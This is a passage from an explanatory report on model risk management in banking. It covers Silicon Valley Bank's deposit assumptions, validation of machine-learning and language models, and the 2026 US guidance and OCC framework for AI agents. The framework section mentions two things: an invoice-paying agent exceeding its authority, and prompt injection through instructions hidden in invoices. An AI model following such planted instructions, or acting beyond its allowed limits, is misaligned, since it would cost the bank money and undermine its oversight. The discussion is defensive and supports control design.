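A validator could test the assumption by following a group of existing accounts. If money leaves at a constant percentage rate, deposits with an average life of three years (roughly a duration of 3) should lose about 28% of their balance in the first year, compared with about 63% for deposits with an average life of one year. That difference is easy to see, but the validator has to exclude new customers' money, which would hide the withdrawals, and use data from a period when rates were rising.

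### The change of April 2022

SVB's new assumption was that its deposits had a longer duration. The bank relied on a consultant's study and its own analysis, but the Federal Reserve considered the change poorly supported. Deposits had grown so fast that the bank had little history for them, and its customers were unlike those of other banks. Interest rates were also rising quickly, which tends to shorten the life of deposits because customers can earn more by moving their money. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* calls the assumption "counterintuitive".

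Deposit assumptions always involve some judgement, and a bank may revise one in good faith after commissioning a study, but SVB was counting on the new assumption to offset a riskier bond portfolio. In March 2022 it had started to remove the hedges that protected its income against rising rates, and it removed the last in July. If the invented bank did the same and the duration of its assets rose from 4 to 5, its loss would be 46% of equity with the new assumption and 82% with the old one. Even with the new assumption, it would be over its limit again. SVB also went back over its EVE limits later in 2022, as its bonds' duration lengthened and customers moved money into accounts that paid interest.

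Some employees may have objected to the change in assumptions. In *Juice the Profits*, the economist Paul Romer quotes a Washington Post report by Gilbert, Frankel and Menn (2023), *Silicon Valley Bank's risk model flashed red. So its executives changed it*, which says executives made the change despite the concerns of some staff. The Federal Reserve's review confirms the change, but the reporters' account of the deliberations relied on two former employees who spoke anonymously.

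SVB changed a second model in October 2022. A federal regulation required it to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress, as measured by its own test. At the end of August, the test showed a shortfall of about $18 billion. Managers then changed the assumptions about undrawn credit lines and about payments during the day, which cut the requirement by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish what the managers intended, but both changes came when the bank was in breach and made the breach look smaller. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* treats them as a pattern of changing how the bank measured its risks instead of fully dealing with them.

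### Checks inside the bank

SVB did not back-test its interest-rate models, and it only occasionally showed the managers who ran its balance sheet how much the results depended on key assumptions. According to the Federal Reserve, the risk group that should have questioned the new assumption acted "more in collaboration than as an effective challenge to the business". The chief risk officer left in April 2022, the month of the change, and the bank did not fill the post until December.

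The internal auditors did better, reporting incorrect input data and weak governance of the models from December 2020, but they lacked the stature to get the problems fixed. The executives who could have fixed them had little financial reason to, since their pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, not on risk measures.

The board's only limit was on net interest income under a gradual one-point fall in rates. Reports of the EVE breaches reached the board's risk committee, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew of them. For most of 2022, SVB forecast that rising rates would increase its income. A bank can earn more this year and still lose economic value, because its long bonds may eventually pay less than its deposits cost. Directors who saw only the income forecast would not have seen that risk. Relying on income forecasts was common. *Hear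 no EVE, see no EVE*, an article in the trade magazine *Risk*, reported that most US banks' disclosures covered only earnings.

### What examiners found, and when

Each year the Federal Reserve and California's state supervisor rated SVB on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. When SVB had less than $100 billion in assets, one examiner covered interest-rate risk, investments, and sometimes liquidity and model risk management in two or three weeks.

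The EVE breaches were evident in the exams for 2020, 2021 and 2022. In the 2020 exam, which began that November, an examiner proposed an advisory about the bank's failure to escalate and correct the breaches. In the 2021 exam, an examiner proposed an observation about the lack of tests on key assumptions. Neither was a formal finding that the bank had to address.

A larger supervisory team took over in 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* cites an internal report showing that SVB was over its EVE limits in the last quarter of that year. In January 2022 the bank told supervisors it was considering a longer duration assumption for its deposits, which did not match its actual experience. In April it showed them its own assessment of its interest-rate risk management, which revealed fundamental weaknesses. The supervisors recorded no concerns and did not change their plans for the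 year. They had discussed a full examination of interest-rate risk in 2022 but postponed it to 2023 to focus on governance and liquidity.

The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) lists a July–August 2022 review of SVB's model risk management that produced no findings. The list does not identify the models examiners looked at, so they may not have reviewed the interest-rate model. Three months later, examiners called the bank's interest-rate simulations unreliable.

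The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022), a letter to SVB's chief executive dated 15 November, contained the first formal finding on the bank's interest-rate model, almost two years after the 2020 exam began. The finding covered the income forecast, which had predicted a rise when income fell, but not the deposit assumption. SVB failed less than four months later with 31 findings of all kinds still open, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had decided to lower its rating for market risk but had not yet told the bank, so the rating was still "satisfactory". They had also spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement, which they never delivered.

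The Federal Reserve blames the delays partly on a culture of consensus in which supervisors kept collecting evidence. The new team also hesitated to contradict colleagues who had given the bank good ratings only months before, particularly while it was making money. Examiners had no specific regulation on interest-rate risk to enforce. GAO later suggested that the lack of an enforceable rule on governance and risk management may have contributed to the delays, according to Banking Dive.

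Limited resources only partly explain the weak supervision of SVB. The Federal Reserve OIG found that supervisors spent 7,919 hours on the bank in 2019 and 6,872 in 2020, even though it was growing fast. In 2022 they spent 24,719 hours but still did not carry out a full review of interest-rate risk. The inspector general thought they focused on risk management processes and paid too little attention to the bank's financial condition. This gives some support to the agencies' 2026 decision to steer examiners towards material financial risks. But back-testing is also a risk management process, and examiners had noticed problems with SVB's back-testing before the losses appeared.

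After supervisors found serious faults in SVB's governance in May 2022, they could also have recommended an enforcement action that restricted its risk-taking until it fixed them. The ECB's extra capital requirements had worked in a similar way, but SVB faced no comparable penalty for delay.

### Competing accounts of the failure

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. The next day customers withdrew about $42 billion, a quarter of the bank's deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's banking regulator closed the bank that morning. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion.

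The Federal Reserve (2023), in the letter introducing its review, called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and admitted that its supervisors had not been forceful enough. GAO's *Bank Regulation* found that regulators had raised concerns but had not taken adequate steps. Rosengren and Comati argue in *Failure of SVB Oversight* that US supervisors in general act aggressively once risks have turned into losses, rather than when banks first take them. The interest-rate model fits this pattern, since supervisors issued the formal finding only after income had started to fall.

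The Federal Reserve also blamed a 2018 law that relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks, and its own shift to less assertive supervision. Michael Barr, who commissioned the review, was partly criticising policies that predated him. Davis Polk, a law firm, pointed out that the inspector general was more critical of supervisory staff and put much less blame on the looser rules. The American Action Forum, a think tank, thought the Federal Reserve should have given more weight to inflation and its own interest-rate increases. Those increases explain why SVB's bonds lost value in 2022, but other banks faced them too. SVB had 55% of its assets in securities, compared with an average of 25% at other large banks, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with 41%.

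The run was also much faster than those at two big US banks in 2008. According to the Federal Reserve, Wachovia lost about $10 billion of deposits over eight days and Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over sixteen. Hardly any bank could survive losing most of its deposits in two days, however good its models. But SVB's depositors had reason to worry, because at the end of 2022 the bank had unrealised losses of $15.2 billion on the bonds it meant to hold to maturity, almost as much as its equity of $15.5 billion.

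A run also removes the gain that the deposit assumption depends on. If all the invented bank's customers leave at once, it has to repay them in full immediately, so nothing offsets the $16 billion loss on its assets, a loss equal to 80% of its equity. A duration of 3 was the more dangerous assumption for a bank whose customers had so much uninsured money to lose.

Still, changing the assumption probably made little difference to the outcome. SVB had tolerated EVE breaches for years before it changed the model, and there is no sign that a longer breach would have forced anyone to act. At JPMorgan, by contrast, a breach of the bankwide VaR limit needed the chief executive's approval. Anyone could also see the losses on SVB's bonds in its published accounts, without a model, but on 1 March 2023 only one of the 24 stock analysts covering SVB recommended selling its shares.

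The income forecast probably did more harm. Managers removed the hedges because the forecast showed falling rates as the threat to profits. Examiners wrote in a November 2022 letter that the simulations had given a false sense of safety and masked the need to act earlier, according to the Federal Reserve OIG.

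## Machine-learning models that validators cannot fully explain

JPMorgan's wrong divisor and Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption were easy to understand once someone looked at them. A validator has less to examine in a machine-learning model, because nobody writes the formula. Software works out from past cases how to combine the inputs, and the resulting model can be accurate but too complicated for anyone to follow.

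Gradient boosting is the most common example in British finance. It made up 32% of the AI uses that firms reported in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. A boosted model adds up the answers of many small decision trees. One tree is easy to read. For example, it might add two points to the estimated chance of default if an applicant earns under $30,000 and has missed a payment. But a model with 500 trees, each with eight possible answers, contains 4,000 such rules and applies 500 of them to every applicant. A validator could read them all and still have little idea why the model rejected someone.

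Validators of these models therefore need a different kind of competence, which is one of the three conditions for effective challenge. They mostly need to be good at designing tests and to know the lending business well enough to notice when a result is absurd, whereas validators of traditional credit models needed to understand the model's theory.

### Checks that still work

The 2011 guidance made no exception for machine learning, so until April 2026 US banks tried to validate these models using its three elements: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

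A holdout test compares the model's forecasts with outcomes in data that the developers set aside, so a validator can run one without knowing how the model works. These tests matter more for machine learning, because a model with thousands of rules can easily fit accidents in its data that will not recur. But they can also mislead. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, discussed the problem with firms in October 2025. Its slides for the meetings, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), point out that the development and test data usually come from the same sample, which may not represent the people to whom the bank will apply the model. For example, if a bank has repayment records only for applicants it accepted, the model can pass its holdout test without being tested on anyone the bank rejected.

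Validators can also compare an opaque model with a simpler one. Suppose that 200 of a bank's 10,000 loans defaulted, and that a boosted model had placed 124 of them in the riskiest fifth of the portfolio, while a simple formula had placed 116 there. Of the defaulted loans, 24 were placed there only by the boosted model and 16 only by the formula. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 27% of the time. The boosted model may therefore be no better, and choosing it would mean giving up a model the bank can explain.

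Comparing a complex model with a simple one can also show what the complex model does differently. On the Bank of England's staff blog, Jung and Bracke (2019) compared the inputs that mattered most in a simple and a complex model of mortgage risk. With a few exceptions, such as the importance of the interest rate, the main drivers were very similar. A validator who gets this result can concentrate on the exceptions.

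In a sensitivity test, the validator might raise the income of each of 10,000 past applicants by 10% and count how often the estimated risk of default goes up. If it goes up for 900 of them, the developers need to explain why. No validator can test every combination of inputs, though. Thirty inputs with ten possible values each give 10³⁰ combinations, so an opaque model may behave strangely on combinations that nobody tested.

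Banks can also monitor a model they cannot explain, but monitoring is less useful when outcomes arrive slowly. The PRA thought that checks every six months might be too rare for a model that recalibrates itself. It suggested that banks approve a fallback model in advance and, in extreme cases, have a way to shut off the original. More frequent checks would help a lot with a fraud model, because customers usually report fraud within weeks, but less with a mortgage model, whose outcomes take years to arrive.

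The review of conceptual soundness suffers most, because validators can't compare a model's reasoning with economic theory if nobody can state that reasoning. They can still examine where the data came from and whether the developers chose a sensible outcome to predict. They can also ask the developers to build in rules, such as never letting a higher income raise the estimated risk. In the invented example of the default model, the validator found the fault in the development documents, and could have found it there even if nobody had been able to read the equations.

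### Shapley values

Banks have tried to partly explain these models with methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a result. In the 2024 survey, 64% of firms used Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among its players. Applied to a model, the method divides the model's estimate among its inputs.

Suppose a model's average estimate of the chance of default is 4%, and its estimate for an applicant with a low income and a missed payment is 15%. The model would estimate 6% given only the low income and 9% given only the missed payment.

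How much each input adds depends on which one we reveal first. If we start with the income, it adds 2 points (from 4% to 6%) and the missed payment adds 9 (from 6% to 15%). If we start with the missed payment, it adds 5 points and the income adds 6. The Shapley value of each input is its average over the two orders, which is 4 points for the income and 7 for the missed payment. Together they account for the whole difference of 11 points. For n inputs, the value of input i is

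φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the model's estimate when it has only those inputs. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets in total, so software usually works from a sample.

The answer is easy to misread. Without the missed payment, the estimate would be 6%, but a loan officer who sees that the missed payment contributed 7 points may conclude that it would be 8%. The two inputs together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method divides the extra equally between them.

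The method's other weakness is how it leaves an input out. Software commonly replaces the input with values from other applicants. This works well if the inputs are unrelated, but people with small incomes rarely have large mortgages. The software may therefore run the model on an applicant who earns $25,000 and has a $2 million mortgage. The model has learned nothing about such applicants, so its output is close to arbitrary, but the explanation still includes it.

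### Evaluations of explanation tools

US law requires a lender that turns someone down to give the main reasons, so a misleading explanation can put a bank in breach of the law as well as confuse its validators. FinRegLab (2022), a US research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school to test whether lenders could trust the available tools for explaining models. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that they applied products from seven technology companies and several open-source tools to a range of lending models. Some tools reliably identified the inputs behind a model's decisions, but no tool was best on every test. A short paper by the team, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, adds that automated searches for less discriminatory versions of a model improved measures of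 fairness.

In later, less encouraging work, PRA staff applied four explanation methods, including Shapley values, to four kinds of model, using data for which they knew the true importance of each input. Only five of the sixteen rankings put the most important input first, and one put the 36th most important input second. The PRA concluded that such methods are likely to mislead users about how a model behaves.

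That conclusion may be a little too strong. When two inputs are correlated, a model can rely on the less important one and predict almost as well. An accurate explanation of that model would then rank the less important input higher, so some of the errors in the rankings may come from the models. Either way, a validator should not treat a list of a model's main inputs as a list of the causes of default.

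*Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026), which presents the research behind the slides, argues that the methods depend on assumptions about data that rarely hold. It gives the example of the Apple Card, a credit card whose issuer appeared in 2019 to give women lower limits than men with similar finances, although gender was not an input. New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination, but the case shows how a validator who reads only a table of Shapley values can miss such a difference. If other inputs stand in for gender, the table still has no row for it. Comparing the limits of men and women with similar finances would reveal the difference without any explanation of the model.

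### Testing language models

The 2011 guidance fits language models less well because it defined models as only methods that produce numbers, and language models produce text. Risk specialists applied it to them anyway. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) keeps the division between conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis but changes what validators examine. Under conceptual soundness, they review the choice between using a model as its vendor trained it and training it further. They also review the prompts (the written instructions given to the model), because a badly designed prompt can introduce risk even if the model stays the same. Under outcomes analysis, they test whether the system is robust and its answers are factually correct.

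A hypothetical assistant answers loan officers' questions about the bank's lending policy. A validator writes 100 questions, phrases each in five ways and gets 470 correct answers out of 500, or 94%. But the 30 wrong answers are spread over 18 questions, so whether a loan officer gets the right answer to one of those questions depends partly on how they phrase it. A test with one phrasing of each question would probably have given about the same accuracy without revealing this problem.

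If a language-model assistant answers 300 representative questions without a mistake, the validator can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. If loan officers ask it 2,000 questions a day, that still allows up to 20 wrong answers a day. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, the validator would need about 3,000 questions answered without a mistake, and someone has to know the right answer to each. A bank could use another language model to mark the answers, but someone would have to validate that model too, and it may make the same mistakes as the assistant.

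Holdout tests are also weaker if the model comes from a vendor. The bank generally cannot see the training data, so it can't be sure that the model wasn't trained on published test questions. Questions about the bank's own unpublished policies are safer. The vendor may also change the model after the bank has tested it.

Many lenders are still working out how to do this. At a meeting in October 2025, the heads of model risk at ten British banks and building societies described gaps in how they classified, listed, monitored and validated AI, according to the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025). The same month, the Bank of England's Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a group of industry experts that advises the Bank, discussed explainability in generative AI and noted that firms often used "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium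 minutes*, 2025). If a bank's policy requires models to be "explainable" without defining the term, validators can't tell from the policy what to check.

### How well firms say they understand their AI

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46% of firms using AI or planning to reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, and 34% reported a complete one. The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which accounted for a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022.

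The 118 firms assessed themselves, and a data scientist and a compliance officer could mean very different things by "complete understanding". A firm might claim complete understanding because it can list a model's inputs and describe how the developers trained it, even though nobody there could predict how the model will treat an unusual applicant. The 34% figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

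A newer survey, published on 26 October 2026, found that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% did so for third-party systems, according to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Third parties provided 39% of all the AI systems reported but 53% of the most material ones, so firms tend to have a weaker understanding of many of the systems their most important decisions depend on.

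Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents relied on vendors' assurances and contracts for highly material third-party systems. A contract may compensate a bank after a failure, but a vendor's assurance is a poor substitute for challenge because the vendor profits from the sale. The article also warns against simple comparisons with 2024, because the respondents and the questions changed. The survey had 196 respondents, but most of its detailed findings come from the 105 that answered in full.

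### British and Canadian rules

The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect on 17 May 2024. It resembles the 2011 US guidance but defines a model more broadly, allowing its output to be qualitative. A system that summarises a loan application in words can therefore count as a model. How hard a model is to explain helps determine its complexity rating, which affects how closely the bank examines it.

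According to the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), the final version of SS1/23 applies only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate required capital. A small lender without that permission could use machine learning for all its credit decisions and still fall outside SS1/23.

Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published its revised Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline explicitly defines models to include AI and machine-learning methods, and it applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. It covers more firms than its British counterpart, but British supervisors have had longer to see how banks apply theirs. Both countries' supervisors took the opposite approach to the US agencies, which left generative and agentic AI out of their 2026 guidance.

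Early results in Britain show that a broad definition does not guarantee close scrutiny. The PRA found cases where a bank's policy rated every AI model as at least medium complexity, but its inventory listed some models as low complexity. It also warned that a bank may underestimate its risk if it uses the same technique in many portfolios and rates each use separately.

### Should a model nobody can explain make important decisions?

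Some critics think banks should not use opaque models for important decisions, however well the models perform in tests. *What's Wrong with Post-hoc XAI Methods for Loan Approval Systems?*, a blog post by responsibleaiinfinance, objects that lenders have traded transparency for performance and then relied on explanations applied after training. A loan can determine whether someone gets a home or an education, so the applicant has a strong claim to a true reason for the decision. The PRA takes the milder view that simpler methods may sometimes be more appropriate, particularly where machine learning adds little accuracy.

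Many firms want to rely on tested performance rather than explanations of how a model works. At meetings the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025, participants said that the traditional emphasis on a model's inner workings was not tenable for increasingly complex AI (Bank of England, 2026). Several wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on what the systems can do. The FCA seems to have some sympathy with this view. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex AI in technical detail, and criticises those that explain how a model works without showing that it produces good outcomes.

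Refusing to use opaque models also has drawbacks. If a boosted model predicts better, a bank that sticks to a simple formula will reject some people who would have repaid. A readable model doesn't guarantee good decisions either, as the failures at JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank showed.

The case for relying on tests is good when mistakes show up quickly and do little damage, as with a system that flags suspicious card payments for a person to check. It is much weaker for a model that predicts losses in a kind of recession the data do not cover, because a validator who cannot explain how the model works has no theory for judging its predictions.

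The firms at the Bank of England's meetings would also benefit from a standard that lets them deploy AI faster, and they have not yet built all the controls that would have to replace an understanding of the models. In the 2026 survey, firms widely reported reviewing AI before deployment, but significantly fewer reported ongoing monitoring and periodic review. The FCA also found that some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve their uses of AI, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

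A bank could keep much of the accuracy of an opaque credit model by running a simple model beside it and sending the applications they disagree on to a loan officer. If the two disagree on 4% of 50,000 applications a year, loan officers would review about 40 a week. The officers would need the authority to overrule either model, and the bank would have to track whether their decisions turned out better. This works less well for a language model that summarises loan files, because no simple formula does the same job. The bank would instead have to limit the task, for example by having the loan officer check the figures in each summary against the original documents before approving the loan.

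## The 2026 guidance and the gap for generative and agentic AI

British supervisors define a model broadly enough to include software that writes text. American supervisors moved in the opposite direction in April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2, which is a little over half as long and considerably looser. SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, or agentic AI, which takes actions such as making payments with limited human direction. In November the OCC gave its own examiners a framework for reviewing both, but said it did not expect banks to use it.

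### Relief for community banks

The OCC had begun to relax its expectations six months earlier for community banks, which it defines as those with under $30 billion in assets. In October 2025 it announced that its guidance did not impose prescriptive requirements such as annual model validations, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Reduces Regulatory Burden on Community Banks Ahead of Broader Industry Reforms*. It also promised not to give a bank negative feedback solely for the frequency or scope of its model validations, as ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025) reported. From January 2026, examiners were to tailor each bank's examination to its size and risks, and the OCC would drop examination steps required only by its own policy.

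The statement about annual validation changed little, because the 2011 guidance was never binding and a yearly review could simply confirm the last validation. The promise about feedback changed more. A narrow validation might check a model's arithmetic but ignore its most important assumption. An examiner could still object, but would need another ground, such as losses that might go unnoticed because the assumption wasn't tested.

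### What changed in April 2026

The OCC called the October bulletin "just the first step" in revising its guidance for all the banks it supervises. The three agencies then revised the guidance jointly, in a text the Federal Reserve distributed as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes it as a shift towards a more flexible, principles-based approach.

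| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A quantitative method that turns data into estimates, even if its inputs are entirely expert judgement | A "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories; simple arithmetic and purely rule-based software do not count |
| Model risk | Harm from decisions based on wrong or misused outputs | "Adverse financial consequences" associated with models |
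| Banks | All banking organisations, though the FDIC generally left out those with under $1 billion in assets | Mainly those with over $30 billion, plus smaller ones with significant exposure to model risk |
| Effective challenge | Depends on incentives, competence and influence | Depends on expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change |
| Inventory | Banks were to keep one for the whole firm | Keeping one is "common industry practice" |
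| Review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Validators | Generally separate from developers and users, though supervisors were to judge independence by results | The quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on organisational structure |
| Use before validation | By temporary exception, with deadlines and limits | Possible for reasons such as "an urgent business need", with appropriate controls |
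| Comments from users | Useful, but possibly biased | Useful |
| Generative and agentic AI | Included if it met the definition of a model | Excluded |
| Non-compliance | From 2021, no criticism for non-compliance alone | No criticism for non-compliance alone |

The narrower definition matters most for borderline cases. JPMorgan's 2012 VaR model would still count as a model because it relied on statistical theory. But its wrong divisor was in a spreadsheet, and a bank could now classify a separate spreadsheet as simple arithmetic and leave it out of the inventory.

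The 2026 guidance keeps competence and influence almost unchanged in its description of effective challenge, but it replaces incentives with independence. It mentions misaligned incentives between developers and validators as a possible conflict of interest, but drops the idea of tying validators' pay to the quality of their work. A validator with no incentive to find faults would satisfy the new wording.

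The agencies also dropped their warning that users seldom question a result that suits them. They now say only that questions from managers and "constructive engagement" with users improve a model. At JPMorgan, the traders' complaint that the old VaR model was too conservative would have looked like constructive engagement. The text, which the two other agencies issued with the FDIC, also doesn't mention a bank's board of directors, which had ultimate responsibility for model risk under the 2011 guidance. Directors still have their general duties, so the omission may make no difference at a well-run bank.

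The agencies have a stronger case for preferring rigour to structure. JPMorgan's reviewers were separate from the traders and still approved a faulty model. However, structure is much easier to inspect. An examiner can read an organisation chart in a few minutes, but has to work through validation reports to find out whether the validators are any good.

The allowance for urgent business needs is riskier, because a unit about to break a limit will nearly always consider its need urgent. The agencies ask a bank that uses an unvalidated model to explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and to consider controls such as closer monitoring. They no longer ask for a deadline for finishing the validation.

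At the same time, the OCC (2026) withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. As a result, examiners lost several practical suggestions, such as having banks list their simpler quantitative tools as well as their models, and having a committee settle disputes between developers and validators.

The guidance's sentence about non-compliance mostly repeats the 2021 rule. In a footnote, the agencies say they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor model risk management. The OCC could therefore still act as it did against JPMorgan in 2013. The separate 2026 standards for matters requiring attention (MRAs) changed examiners' powers more, since they generally require a violation of law or a serious financial risk before examiners can issue an MRA.

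### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

In another footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because the technology is "novel and rapidly evolving." They add that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover. Other AI stays in scope, including the boosted decision trees that many lenders use.

The 2011 definition covered only methods that produce numbers, so a language model that summarised loan files was outside it even before the exclusion. Back-testing also suits such a system badly, because there is no later event to compare a summary with.

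But some generative systems produce numbers. Suppose a bank replaces a boosted credit model with a language model that reads each application and estimates the applicant's chance of default. The new model makes the same decisions about the same people and is probably harder to explain. Yet the 2026 guidance covers the boosted model but not the language model. If the bank's validators have been slow to approve the boosted model, the lending unit now has another reason to prefer the language model.

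Novelty is also a strange reason for leaving a system out, since a bank knows least about the failures of its newest technology. The 2026 guidance consists of general principles, and many of them, such as stating a model's purpose, testing it before use and monitoring its performance, apply to a language model with little adjustment. The agencies could argue that detailed expectations would soon have gone out of date, but that concern applies much less to general principles. British and Canadian supervisors evidently thought that principles could cover AI.

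The agencies promised to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, "in the near future", according to Davis Polk (2026). In May the law firm Orrick (2026) noted that this request for information might shape later supervisory expectations. In June Quartz (2026) still described the request as a plan. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), from mid-November, includes the April guidance and a framework by state supervisors in its regulatory background but no request for information, so the agencies had probably not issued it by then.

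Supervisors still questioned banks about AI. Quartz reported in June that they were scrutinizing it in routine examinations, and that one concern was how systems that combine data from several sources affect privacy and compliance. By October all three federal agencies were asking banks about their controls over AI, according to a Reuters report cited in Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026). A bank could therefore face questions about its language models even though no federal model risk guidance covered them.

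### The OCC's framework of November 2026

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, introduced the framework for examiners. The OCC follows a recent executive order in using "super intelligence" for everything that federal law used to call artificial intelligence, though the term usually refers to AI far more capable than people. It therefore covers even an ordinary fraud-detection program, although the OCC says the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems. The agency prepared the document with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

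The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. An invented example shows how they fit together. A bank wants an AI agent to pay invoices of up to $10,000 each from suppliers already on an approved list.

Under *purpose*, the bank would record what the agent may and may not do, who may start it, and which data and systems it may use. If the agent pays a genuine $12,000 invoice, the bank has lost nothing, but the agent has exceeded its authority. According to Crowell & Moring, examiners may treat such an action as a control failure even if it seems reasonable. This standard is useful because an agent that exceeds one limit harmlessly may exceed another and lose the bank a lot of money.

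Under *risk*, the bank would consider what happens if the agent pays the wrong person and whether the bank could get the money back. The *control* pillar covers safeguards against such payments, including human approval and the security of the agent's access. Invoices are a particular danger because a fraudster can hide instructions in one, and the agent may follow those instead of the bank's. This technique is called prompt injection.

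*Oversight* means naming the people who watch the agent and answer for it. The *resilience* pillar deals with a problem that ordinary system monitoring can miss. As National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* points out, an agent may pay the wrong people while running without any technical fault. A limit of 20 payments an hour would cap the bank's losses at $200,000 an hour, and a switch that stops the agent would end them if someone noticed the problem. *Assurance* means collecting evidence that all these controls work, through testing, records and audits.

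### Four tiers of risk

The OCC also offers examiners four illustrative tiers, which Crowell & Moring and Steptoe set out. A use's tier depends on seven factors: the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the sensitivity of the system's data, and the system's autonomy, explainability, and origin.

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
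| 1, critical | Acts directly with little or no human approval; mistakes are serious and hard to reverse | Paying money autonomously; deciding on credit in real time; releasing payments held for suspected fraud |
| 2, high | Acts under human monitoring, or strongly influences a decision | Helping to underwrite loans; contacting customers; dealing with money-laundering alerts; changing internal code or access to data |
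| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; mistakes are reversible | Summarising documents for credit memos; helping with research |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action and has no access to customer or financial data | General questions from staff; code assistance |

The invoice agent would probably belong in tier 1. If a clerk had to approve each payment, the bank could argue for a lower tier for the same software. The OCC classifies uses by their consequences and by how much authority people hand over, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

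Coding assistants appear in two risk tiers. Those that suggest lines of code for a programmer to copy are low risk, but those that can change the bank's internal code or decide who has access to its data are high risk. An examiner therefore learns little about a tool's risk from the label "productivity tool". Crowell & Moring recommends classifying these tools by their permissions and their possible effect on live systems. It also notes that New York's financial regulator suggested in May 2026 that code written by AI may need extra testing and human oversight before a bank uses it.

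The framework gives no scoring formula and does not attach particular controls to a tier, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. Examiners must therefore decide how to weigh the seven factors. The bank's first classification will matter a good deal, and the unit that wants to use an agent will often know the most about what the agent does. That unit has an incentive to choose a low tier, the same incentive that a lending unit once had for calling its model a "tool".

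### Human oversight

The OCC distinguishes two forms of oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves each output or action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. How closely people should be involved depends on the consequences, whether the bank can undo an action, and how many actions there are, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

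When an agent proposes many actions, human approval can easily become a formality, or "a nominal click", in the OCC's phrase quoted by Crowell & Moring. Suppose the invoice agent proposes 600 payments a day and one clerk must approve them all in an eight-hour shift. The clerk has 48 seconds for each. If comparing an invoice with the original order takes three minutes, the bank needs nearly four clerks. With only one, it can claim a human in the loop, but the clerk will have to approve most payments without checking them.

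A reviewer may also need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change or stop an action, according to the National Law Review. This list covers competence and influence, but not incentives. A clerk whose manager counts approved invoices has a reason to approve quickly, even with the authority to reject them. The bank could test its reviewers without losing money by adding a few false invoices each week and counting how many they reject. If a clerk approves eight out of ten false invoices, the clerk's approvals are nearly worthless as a control.

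A person who monitors an agent without approving its actions beforehand can only help if there is time to act. If a payment becomes irrevocable after ten seconds and the alert takes a minute to reach someone, it arrives too late to stop that payment, though the person can still stop the next one. This oversight suits actions that the bank can reverse or that individually do little harm.

### Validation and independent challenge

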